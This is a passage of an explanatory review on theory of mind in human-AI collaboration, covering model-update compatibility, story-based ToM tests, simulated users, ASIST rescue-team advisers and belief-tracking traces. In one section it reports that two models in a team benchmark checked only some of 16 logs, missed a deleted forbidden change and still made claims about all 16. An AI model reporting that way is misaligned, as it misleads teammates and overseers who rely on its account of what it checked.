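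An update then corrects Marvin's errors on the small circles but makes it fail on the large squares, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%. The player doesn't know about the change and needlessly keeps overriding Marvin on the small circles. The 85 correct judgements that the player accepts earn 340 cents, but the 5 wrong ones on large squares cost 80, leaving 260. A player who understood the new Marvin would have earned 380.

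Bansal and colleagues recommend checking updates for backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. In the other 6%, the new version is wrong where the user had good reason to trust the AI. Chatbots change often, and a company that publishes only the new version's higher accuracy doesn't tell users which of their habits now lead to mistakes.

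### Predicting the next answer

An experimenter can measure whether someone understands an AI by asking them, before the chatbot answers a question, what it will say, or at least whether it will be right. This is more direct than reading their prompts for signs of understanding, and it needs no raters because the prediction can be checked against the chatbot's actual answer.

Counting correct predictions is not enough to measure how well someone understands a chatbot, because a chatbot that is usually right is easy to predict. Suppose a chatbot gets 71 of 100 questions right. A user who always expects it to be right makes 71 correct predictions without understanding its weaknesses. Another user correctly expects 18 of its 29 errors but also doubts 12 of its correct answers, which makes 77 correct predictions. The two totals are close, but the first user would catch none of the errors and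 the second would catch most. Researchers should therefore report separately how many errors people foresee and how many correct answers they doubt.

Kelly and colleagues used a coarser version of this test, since their participants estimated the AI's total score on 12 questions at a time. Someone who correctly predicts a score of nine may be wrong about which nine questions the AI will answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues also cite research in which people predicting an AI's behaviour started from their own abilities. A good test should therefore include questions that are easy for people and hard for the AI, and the reverse.

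Such a test would also help check Riedl and Weidmann's explanation. If people do well with a chatbot because they can work out what it knows, those with high collaborative ability should be better at predicting its errors, including on questions they could not answer themselves.

The same test works in the other direction. Some people in ChatBench gave a provisional answer before they could consult the chatbot, and an experimenter could ask the chatbot to predict that answer from the person's earlier ones. This would show whether the chatbot models its user at all, but not whether the two agree about the problem.

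## Chat assistants trained to reason about minds

Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that people do better with a chatbot when they think about what it knows. Likewise, a chatbot might be a better assistant if it were better at working out what its user knows and wants. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* and found little benefit. How much that result means depends on how researchers measure theory of mind in a language model.

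### A story, a question and fixed answers

The usual test is a written variant of the Sally-Anne test, in which the model reads a short story and picks an answer from a fixed list. Early results conflicted. According to *ToMBench* (2024), two groups found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories, while other evidence suggested that models were relying on accidental clues in the text.

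Even without such clues, these tests would still treat the model as an observer. A model that correctly predicts what someone will do may still respond poorly to that person. In a real conversation, nobody lists the options or points out that someone's belief matters. The assistant has to act on the user's belief, such as by explaining a step the user has missed, and its reply changes what the user believes.

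*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use what they infer about people's minds. The team wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one story, a can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper picks it up and walks to the till. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

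| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question, so a score of 15% means GPT-4o usually gave the wrong answer. Presumably it judged the purchase by what the reader knows about the crisps.

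Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt for the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o to 82.8% and 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. These models could often use a belief when it was in the prompt, but they did not reliably take it into account without that. All four models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

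### Predicting rock without playing paper

SimpleToM still asks about a character in a story. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models act for themselves. They call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that agent functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the number of points a player loses per round compared with the best possible play against that partner:

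regret = Σ(*b* − *r*) / *T*,

where *T* is the number of rounds, *b* is what the best play would have earned in each round, and *r* is what the player earned.

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to always play paper, which earns 1 point per round. A random player averages 0 points per round, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best strategy's, is 1.

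Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move with 96.8% accuracy but had a regret of 0.97, so it played almost as badly as a random player. Mixtral 8x7B predicted about as accurately and had a regret of 0.54. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to each move it predicted.

The researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, which may have kept the models from using their predictions when choosing moves. But when the researchers gave Mixtral its own prediction before it moved, its regret was 0.64. The newer Llama-3 70B did worse than a simple program that learned the game from scratch, even when it was told exactly what the opponent would do.

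A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves. Skill at predicting an opponent is therefore poor evidence of skill at playing, and vice versa. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The software car sellers had a similar problem when they stated the buyer's priorities correctly and then made concessions without getting anything in return.

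### Two prompts and two kinds of training

Gong and colleagues took GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and applied four published methods for improving theory of mind:

- **Foresee and reflect** is a prompt that tells the model to work out what the user needs, predict their next questions and decide what to add.
- **Perspective-taking** is a prompt that tells the model to consider what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood, and then to write a reply that suits them.
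- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on stories with correct answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for answering questions about such stories correctly. The researchers could apply it only to Llama.

The researchers rewrote the training stories in the first person, replacing the main character's name with "I", because an assistant takes part in its conversations. One question began, "In which room does I think that Liam will search". The stories were still about hidden objects, and the model still answered quiz questions about them.

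Gong and colleagues report that the methods improved scores on story tests, but most of the gains were small. On 1,200 questions about nested beliefs, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. Llama's score rose from 33.5% to between 37.5% and 38.8%. On a test closer to the Sally-Anne story, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. The one large gain came from reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's score on that test from 60.5% to 80.6%.

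### Nine tasks with simulated users

They then tested the models in conversation with simulated users on nine tasks. Five were subjects from ChatBench, the dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. The others were writing code, editing documents and two sets of supportive conversations. These are the overall changes on ChatBench, in percentage points:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (71.4% unmodified) | GPT-4o (83.2% unmodified) |
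|---|---|---|
| Foresee and reflect | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| Perspective-taking | −1.53 | −0.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.76 | +0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.57 | – |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Gong and colleagues call the 1.76-point drop significant in one place, but their test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.09. Of the 35 results for individual subjects, only one passed the usual threshold, a 6.6-point drop in physics for the fine-tuned Llama. The researchers tested each result for both a rise and a fall, so three or four would be expected to pass by chance.

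Coding and document editing scores did not change significantly either. The fine-tuned Llama's coding score fell by about four percentage points, a difference of only four tasks out of 100.

The methods helped more with supportive conversation. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average score on one set from 7.37 to 7.58. On the other set, all three methods raised it by 0.06 to 0.18. Perspective-taking also helped Llama slightly. But both kinds of training lowered its ethics score on both sets, by as much as 0.40 with reinforcement learning.

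Theory of mind may not have produced the gains. The foresee-and-reflect prompt also included an instruction to keep a supportive tone, which alone could raise an empathy score. Gong and colleagues did not test a prompt with only that instruction, so they could not separate the two explanations.

### A hundred people with different favourites

They also recruited 100 people and gave half of them versions of GPT-4o and the other half versions of Llama. Each person chose a familiar problem, such as a breakup or poor sleep, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round they ranked the replies from all the versions without knowing which was which, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

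The researchers measured how far people agreed with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three people rank replies A, B and C, and we add up the ranks each reply receives. If everyone puts A first, B second and C third, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, which are as far apart as they can be, and W is 1. If each reply comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0. If two people choose the order A, B, C and the third chooses C, B, A, the totals are 5, 6 and 7. Then

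W = *S* / *S*max = (1 + 0 + 1) / (9 + 0 + 9) = 0.11,

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average, and *S*max is its value under full agreement.

W was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. If 50 people rank at random, W averages 1/50, or 0.02, so the participants agreed no more than expected by chance.

People may rank the versions differently because they notice no difference between them, or because they notice one and want different things. Gong and colleagues favour the first explanation but allow for the second. Participants' comments give the second some support, since some wanted sympathy before advice and others wanted a short to-do list. Everyone ranked the versions three times, so the researchers could check whether each person kept choosing the same one, which would mean that the differences were noticeable.

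The average ranks, which are easier to interpret, imply that the modified versions beat the plain GPT-4o in about 51% of comparisons and the plain Llama in about 52%. With around 150 rankings in each group, the margin of error is at least six percentage points for GPT-4o and nearly as large for Llama. A strong general preference for the modified versions is therefore unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

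The comments also suggest what better theory of mind would look like. People complained that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking questions, repeated advice they had already tried, and recommended professional help when they had only mentioned feeling down. Hidden-object stories give a model little practice at avoiding these mistakes.

### How much the study can rule out

Most of the versions barely improved at theory of mind, so they are weak evidence about what better theory of mind would do. But the Llama trained by reinforcement learning gained 20 points on the Sally-Anne-style test. It did no better on ChatBench, and people ranked it first only 11% of the time, the least of the five Llama versions. This is the study's best evidence that success on stories does not carry over to conversation, though the model may have learned to answer that kind of story question without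 getting much better at understanding people.

The study also used no real people on goal-oriented tasks, because Gong and colleagues considered the simulations reliable enough. There is some reason to doubt this, since the gap between users of GPT-4o and users of Llama was about six points for real people in the original ChatBench data but 12 points for simulated users. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

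*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated ones too cooperative and rarely ambiguous, which made AI agents look more successful. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones.

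A user who always says clearly what they want leaves an assistant little to infer, so the simulation may have hidden a benefit that real, vaguer users would have received. Newer models than those tested might make better use of the prompts, or might gain little from them because they already behave that way.

The results therefore support only the conclusion that practising on stories is an unreliable way to improve an assistant. An assistant may still benefit from understanding its user.

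### Training on the user's next reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict how the user would respond to its own drafts. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the larger Qwen3-32B played the user. The method works as follows:

1. The assistant decides whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final.
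2. If it writes a draft, it predicts the user's reply before showing anything.
3. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times.
4. During training, the simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, and the assistant learns to predict all of these replies.
5. The assistant also earns a reward for completing the task, with a small penalty for taking up the user's time.

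To test whether the predictions mattered, Zeng and colleagues trained another version that drafted, predicted and revised in the same way but never learned from the user's actual replies.

| Task | Ordinary training | Drafting and revising | The same, plus learning from replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 74.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Code tests passed | 48.9% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Overlap with the target document (0 to 100) | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

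The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of learning from replies. Each difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers repeated the comparison without the penalty for the user's time, learning from replies again helped on all three tasks, by 5.0, 6.3 and 1.1 points. It also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Pushing the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores.

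This training is closer to the assistant's job than a story about Liam is, because the assistant predicts the reaction of the person it is helping and can immediately use the prediction to fix its draft. Similarly, Hua and colleagues found that in bargaining, predicting the other side's next action mattered more than inferring its preferences.

However, the assistant had to anticipate only one kind of user, a larger model from its own family. People are probably harder to predict, so simulation could exaggerate a benefit here, whereas it may have hidden one in the study by Gong and colleagues. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) also warns that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. An assistant that learns to satisfy such a user could learn to make the same mistakes. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with people.

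*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) also trained models on conversations, using simulated users whose mental states the researchers knew. Three small models got better at acting on users' preferences in separate tests. Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model also improved on all three story tasks, while OLMo-3-7B improved on one and got worse on two. Training on conversations may therefore improve performance on stories more than the reverse, though no single study has compared the two.

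### Asking for one key and needing two

An assistant can also show that it understands someone by what it does for them. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) placed an agent in a grid of doors, keys and gems with a simulated partner. The partner walks towards a gem and gives an instruction that may be incomplete or ambiguous. The agent has to infer which gem the partner wants and plan the next steps for both of them. In one scenario, the partner stands beside a red door and asks for a red key, but a second red door blocks the way, so a helpful agent brings two keys.

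The researchers used only prompts, with no further training. A short prompt contained two worked problems, and a longer one contained seven worked examples with reasoning and some extra rules. They also gave the task to 52 students, who saw the same information that was in the short prompt.

| Who acted as the agent | Inferred the goal | Planned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 50% | 25% |
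| GPT-4o, longer prompt | 85% | 75% |
| Students | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o with the longer prompt performs about as well as people. But the students had only two worked problems, and GPT-4o did much worse than them with the same amount of help. There were only 20 scenarios, so the five-point lead with the longer prompt is a difference of one scenario. The extra rules also covered finding short routes and checking the grid, so better theory of mind may explain only part of the improvement. With either prompt, GPT-4o sometimes inferred the right goal and still made a bad plan.

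### Current models as teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 240 team tasks. Each model first tried a task alone with all the information, and the researchers counted only the tasks it could solve alone. It then worked in a team of two to five, mostly with other language models. One teammate followed a script that caused a problem, for example by withholding an important fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut.

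Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at the default setting, with 76.6 out of 100. Every model scored between 20 and 47 points lower with the difficult teammate than with a well-behaved one. The five leading models nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. But on average they passed only 45% of the tests in which an upset colleague who knew a fact the team needed withdrew from the work.

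Some failures began when a model didn't notice that a colleague needed help. In one task, a supplier emails a purchasing team that prices will rise on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day and has probably not seen the email. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same email four times but protected only its own orders. Claude did better in a hospital task, where Astra never opened a colleague's surgery list. In a closer study of six models, 88 of 91 failures to take the initiative happened because the model never noticed the need. When the models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs.

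In negotiations, the leading models asked about a pushy teammate's needs in 99% of runs but then accepted that teammate's inferior offer in 81%. The resulting deals still had 95% of the best possible combined value.

Across all the tasks, 46% of the 5,415 failures came after the model had recognised the problem, and the share was 62% for the leading models. The true shares may be higher, because the count includes only problems that a model mentioned in its messages. The knowing-doing gap therefore still exists in current models, and more reasoning does not close it evenly. At higher effort, models took the initiative more often but also gave in more easily in negotiations.

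These tests included no human teammates, and a scripted colleague is less adaptable than a real one, but they show how one agent can mislead a whole team. In a coding task, 16 teammates each submitted a log, and one of them had deleted the evidence of a forbidden change. In 74% of their runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about all 16. Teammates who relied on that report would have agreed with each other about logs that nobody had read.

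## Software that tracks what each teammate believes

In the concert hall example, checking the six disputed facts gave both organisers all ten right answers, but someone first had to know which six were disputed. Software could find them by listening to both people, recording what each seems to believe, and alerting them when the records differ. It would need some theory of mind for each person, plus the comparison that Andrews and colleagues found missing from an earlier framework for robot teams. It would not need to be able to do the team's task itself, whether that is cooking, flying or bargaining.

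### Rescue teams in Minecraft

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a four-year attempt to build such software, called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). DARPA's programme summary, *ASIST*, says the agents were meant to infer people's goals and knowledge, predict what they would need, and help the team maintain shared models. Several research groups built agents for the same test, a Minecraft game in which people search a collapsed building for victims. *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (ASU News, 2024) reports that the resulting public dataset contains 1,160 games.

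The first study involved people playing alone, so it could not test differences in belief between teammates. Huang et al. (2023) had 57 people each play three ten-minute missions. They taught some players that a device beeps twice at the door of a room with a badly injured victim, and that such victims are worth more points. They taught others only about the points and told the rest neither fact. Three graduate students then watched recordings and judged which training each player had received. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Three AI agents from different groups were right 64%, 75% and 80% of the time.

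The agents had an easier job in one respect, because they could use the game's log of events and some survey answers, while the students had only the video and could not replay it. Still, the result shows that software can infer some of what a person knows from what that person does, without asking.

### One marker with two meanings

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, then studied teams of three. Players could leave numbered blocks outside rooms to tell teammates what was inside, and each player had a legend explaining the numbers. Two players had legend A and the third had legend B, but none of them knew that the legends might differ.

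| Marker | Legend A | Legend B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

When a player with legend B finds an injured person and leaves a 1, the others take it to mean they should skip the room. This is the vast meadow problem with a symbol instead of a phrase, and again nothing about the message itself looks wrong.

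The software, called ToMCAT, had to work out who held legend B. It used two kinds of evidence, the victims that appeared on each player's screen and the markers that each player put down. Suppose, to simplify, that players follow their own legend nine times in ten. At first each of the three is equally likely to hold legend B. Player 3 then puts a 1 beside a regular victim, which is correct under legend B and a mistake under legend A. The probability that player 3 holds legend B rises from 1/3 to

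0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82,

and if player 3 does the same thing again, it rises to 0.98.

This simple version could go wrong if the players talked, because they might agree to use legend A, and player 3 would then mark rooms just like the other two. ToMCAT therefore has a separate variable for the legend the team has adopted. It learns from past missions how likely each marker is for every combination of the player's own legend, the team's legend, and whether the player has just seen a victim. If player 3 starts marking rooms the way the others do, the software can attribute this to a team agreement instead of concluding that player 3 had legend A all along.

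The team variable represents a shared mental model only crudely. It has a single value for the whole mission, so it cannot capture a team changing its mind halfway through. ToMCAT also did not use the players' voice chat, where they would have made any agreement.

In tests on 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the player with legend B 65% of the time, against 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it was right only 41% of the time. Human observers, whose performance Soares and colleagues describe as comparable to the software's, were right 33% of the time, which is no better than chance. The difference between 41% and 33% is a single mission, and someone guessing would do at least as well as ToMCAT more than a third of the time.

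Most of the software's mistakes came from missions where players hardly used the markers or invented their own uses for them. One player used a 2 to mark rooms full of rubble. Because no victim was nearby, the software took the marker as a sign of legend B.

ToMCAT also started with the information that exactly one legend was different. An adviser with that information would not need to work out whose it was, because it could ask the three players to read their legends aloud and they would find the problem in seconds. In an ordinary team, nobody knows in advance that a difference exists or what it is about, and Soares and colleagues leave this problem for later work. They did not test an intervention, although the software updates its estimates every second, and in one mission where players used the markers a lot, those estimates were nearly certain within a few minutes.

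### Clues that have not spread

Teammates can also hold different beliefs because one of them knows something the others haven't heard. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, which is not an ASIST study, looked for such gaps in the chat logs of 29 teams of five people. Each team had to identify the culprit in an art theft. Each person received one clue shared by the whole team and one private clue, and the answer was obvious only to someone who had all six. People could message only certain teammates, depending on their assigned network.

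Westby and Riedl paired each person with a software agent that read the same messages. The agent kept one estimate of what that person believed about the five suspects and one for each teammate who could write to them. After five minutes of chat, 66% of the people named the right culprit. The agents were right 77% of the time, though the researchers had tuned them on the same data. People with more teammates to listen to did worse, whereas the agents did best with four. People also gave too little weight to vague clues, such as a remark that the culprit was probably not suspect 4.

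The shadows could then pass on information. Each compared its own person's beliefs with its estimate of a teammate's and looked for the message that would bring the two closest together. It measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*),

where *q* is the probability that the first person gives each suspect and *p* is the probability that the teammate gives the same suspect. Suppose A is 80% sure of suspect 1 and gives the other four 5% each, while B thinks all five are equally likely. Then *D* is 0.83. If one available message would raise B's belief in suspect 1 to 30%, the gap would fall to 0.53. If another would raise it to 50%, the gap would fall to 0.19, so the shadow sends that one.

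With these messages, the shadows' accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.1%. Randomly chosen messages raised it to 79.0%, so more than a third of the gain came from sending any message. The rest, about three percentage points, came from choosing messages based on what the teammate seemed not to know.

No person ever saw these messages, so the gain was only in the software's answers. People who already struggled to absorb what their teammates wrote might have ignored an extra message or been overloaded by it. The rule also has the weakness that it moves B towards A whether or not A is right, like one concert hall organiser copying the other's list. It worked here because most of what people passed on was true and the clues together pointed to one answer.

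### What advisers achieved with live teams

In ASIST's third study, AI advisers sent text messages to real teams while they played. Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter, and played two missions. *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the teams' conversations, lists eight conditions: six with different AI advisers, one with a human adviser, and one with no adviser.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, report on one of the six, an agent that had no model of the building or the rescue. It estimated qualities of the team, such as coordination and motivation, from measures that other research groups' software supplied. It could then, for example, congratulate a player or point out that someone was ignoring a teammate's requests.

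The 13 teams with this adviser had the lowest mission scores of any group, although they had the best rating for collective effort. The advice may not have caused the low scores, because these teams had also scored lower on tests of gaming skill beforehand, and their adviser spoke less than any other. Human advisers were also a low standard for comparison, since teams with one did not score significantly better across the whole study than teams with no adviser. Watching a team and telling it something useful is therefore hard for people too.

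After the agent pointed out ignored requests, players ignored fewer of them in 12 of 18 missions, but this is weak evidence that the message worked. If each mission had an even chance of improving, at least 12 would improve about 12% of the time. The agent also spoke only when the problem was already bad, and a problem at its worst tends to ease by itself. After the agent reminded players to help teammates who had many unanswered requests, the situation improved in only two of 20 missions.

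Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages from all six advisers by content and compared them with the scores in the second mission:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 3% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | 7% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | 30% | −0.24 |

The kind of message the advisers sent most often was associated with worse results. In one 15-minute mission, an adviser told the team 38 times to keep going and do its best teamwork, which may well have distracted the team.

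The correlations use each type's share of the messages a team received, so a larger share of encouragement meant a smaller share of everything else. Good play may also have caused some of the informative messages, since an adviser can announce that five victims are ready for transport only after the team has treated them. Williams and colleagues therefore make a plausible case for giving teams facts instead of encouragement, but they have not shown that the facts raised scores.

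One of the informative messages is close to the idea behind the art-theft shadows. The adviser suggested that a player who knew about a shortcut tell the others "if our teammates do not yet know", leaving that player to share a fact that might not have spread.

### Six searches, traced line by line

ToMCAT had access to every player's screen, but in most teams, software would have to infer people's beliefs from what they say. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025), presented at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL in 2026, tested how well language models do this.

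They used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. The searcher looked for coloured boxes while the director, using a map that was partly wrong, gave instructions by audio link. Six of the recordings, containing 1,142 utterances in total, came with video from a camera on the searcher's head.

After each utterance, the observer had to update a trace, a written record of what each person believed, wanted and had committed to do, what each thought the other believed, and any belief they had in common. If nothing had changed, the observer wrote "no change". Three language models made traces from the transcripts alone: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Google's Gemma. All three are well behind current models. Two students, also without the video, made traces separately and then settled their differences. The researchers treated traces that people made with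 the video as the truth.

### Four ways to be wrong about a box

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort the mismatches into four types, which they worked out from two other conversations. The examples below are all about boxes and rooms.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | Two beliefs about the same thing cannot both be true | The searcher believes the green box is in room 3, and the director believes it is in room 2 |
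| False belief | A recorded belief is wrong according to the video trace | The director believes room 3 has a pink box, but the trace from the transcript has the director believing it is a green one |
| Unsupported belief | The trace adds something that the video trace neither confirms nor contradicts | The trace gives the searcher a new goal of following directions, where the video trace records no new goal |
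| Omission | The trace leaves out something that the video trace contains | The director now wants the searcher to go to corridor 2, but the trace says "no change" |

They rank the types in this order of severity. Someone who acts on a contradicted or false belief may walk into the wrong room, whereas an omission may still be filled in.

The contradictions in the first row are defined as disagreements between the searcher and the director, but the language model that counted them was told to count conflicts between two traces, one from the transcript and one from the video. In the example it was given, the video trace put the searcher at a cardboard box and the other trace put the searcher in room 1. So the contradictions it counted were mainly the observer's mistakes, and the searcher and the director may have agreed perfectly.

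The instructions also did not clearly separate contradictions from false beliefs. Their example of a false belief was a trace in which the searcher is not in a room when the video trace records that the searcher is, which is a contradiction. This may be one reason why the counts contain thousands of contradictions and almost no false beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest another reason, that an observer in doubt can always write "no change".

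### From a count to a score

To compare observers, the researchers turn the counts into a score:

1. Add up the four types, multiplying each by a weight if some matter more than others. Here all the weights are 1.
2. Divide by the number of utterances, which gives *s*, the discrepancies per utterance.
3. Rescale so that the best case in the study scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

*S* = 1 − (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min).

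In the first conversation, o3-mini's trace had 30 contradictions, 6 false beliefs, 86 unsupported beliefs and 55 omissions, or 177 in all. The conversation has 173 utterances, so *s* is 177/173 = 1.02. The best case in the study was o3-mini on the second conversation, with 0.82 per utterance, and the worst was Claude Sonnet 4 on the third, with 3.31. The score is therefore

*S* = 1 − (1.02 − 0.82) / (3.31 − 0.82),

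which comes to 0.917 with unrounded figures.

The score shows only where a trace falls between the best and worst in this study. A trace that scored 0.917 has about one discrepancy per utterance, and the trace with the perfect score of 1 has 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances. If someone added a model that made six errors per utterance, o3-mini's score on the first conversation would rise to 0.96 without any change in its trace.

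The weights matter as well. These are the totals for all six conversations:

| | o3-mini | Gemma | People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief contradictions | 181 | 813 | 958 | 931 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 446 | 233 | 1,510 |
| Omissions | 394 | 1 | 383 | 930 |
| Total | 1,238 | 1,265 | 1,577 | 3,396 |
| Per utterance | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 2.97 |

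o3-mini and Gemma are practically tied when the weights are equal. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, in order of severity, Gemma's total would be about 70% higher than o3-mini's.

### An accurate record of a disagreement

The score measures how accurately an observer tracks the teammates' beliefs, not how far the teammates agree, although the researchers call it a measure of the coherence of a shared mental model. Suppose the searcher thinks the green box is in room 3 and the director thinks it is in room 2. An observer who records both beliefs correctly has no discrepancies and gets full marks, even though the teammates disagree. If the observer wrongly recorded that both believe the box is in room 3, the score would fall, although the record would show the teammates agreeing.

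Counting how often the searcher's beliefs clash with the director's in the video traces could also measure how coherent a team is. An adviser needs both this figure and a measure of how often its own records are wrong.

A more practical difficulty is that each language model compared its own trace with the video trace, and Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the people's. Gemma found only one omission in its own trace across 1,142 utterances, while the judges found hundreds in every other trace. Gemma may have left out almost nothing, or it may be bad at noticing what is missing.

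The researchers checked the judges' findings by hand for the first conversation. Of the discrepancies the judges had flagged, 88% were real for o3-mini, 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 52% for the people. Removing the false alarms changes the ranking, because it lowers the count from 177 to 155 for o3-mini, from 186 to 147 for Gemma and from 187 to 98 for the people. At least in this conversation, the people seem to have been clearly better than the models, though this is uncertain because the check didn't cover discrepancies the judges missed.

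But 98 real errors in 173 utterances is still a lot for two people who had discussed every line. Some were unavoidable, because if the searcher sees a box and says nothing, no reader of the transcript can know about it. It is therefore fairer to compare a model with a person who has the same transcript than with a perfect record.

The video shows which room the searcher is in, and the director's screen shows the map, but neither shows what the director believes. The people who watched the video were also inferring beliefs, though from much better evidence.

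Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that language models' errors come mainly from spatial references and hesitations. In one example, the director says "uh" mid-description and o3-mini attributes a new goal to the director. Each example is convincing, but they do not count how many errors each cause produced. They also argue that unsupported beliefs pile up in longer conversations. Their figures do not support this, since o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 added the most unsupported beliefs per utterance in the fourth conversation, which was the second shortest.

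### Spotters and photographers

The same researchers, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, used the four types on a larger scale in a companion study, *Are you with me?* (2026). Twenty pairs played four eight-minute levels of a video game in which both players stood on the same tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the photographer had binoculars but no descriptions.

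This time the definitions compare the teammates' beliefs. A contradiction means that the two players believe opposite things, and an omission means that one player's mental model lacks something the other believes. A language model detected both. The researchers say that it tracks mental models about as well as human annotators do, but the students did poorly with the search transcripts, so matching human annotators doesn't show that it is very accurate.

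The model found 1,447 discrepancies, or about 18 per pair in each level. Most were omissions, some of which may have been harmless because the task deliberately gave the two players different information. A photographer who has found the water tower does not need the rest of the spotter's description of it. The software would need a model of which player needs which information to identify the omissions that matter, and the software pilot in the drone crews lacked such a model.

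The researchers then predicted how many discrepancies each pair would have in the last level from its average over the first three. Across the 20 pairs, the predicted and actual numbers correlated at 0.56.

That may reflect only stable differences between pairs, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out. If one pair usually has about 30 discrepancies per level and another about 12, the average of three levels will predict the fourth quite well, even if no misunderstanding ever leads to another. The counts are also not divided by the number of utterances, unlike those in the search study, so a talkative pair could have more discrepancies just because it said more. A stable difference would still help a trainer decide which pairs need practice, but it would not help an adviser decide when to interrupt.

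The evidence for a link to performance is even weaker, because the researchers compared the task scores of only two teams. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5. When two teams differ on both measures, the one with fewer discrepancies would score higher half the time by chance.

Many pairs had fewer contradictions by the fourth level, while omissions stayed steady. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people may resolve open disagreements by talking but keep forgetting to mention things. The researchers suggest repairing contradictions through discussion and omissions through a fixed routine for sharing information.

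### Asking the people themselves

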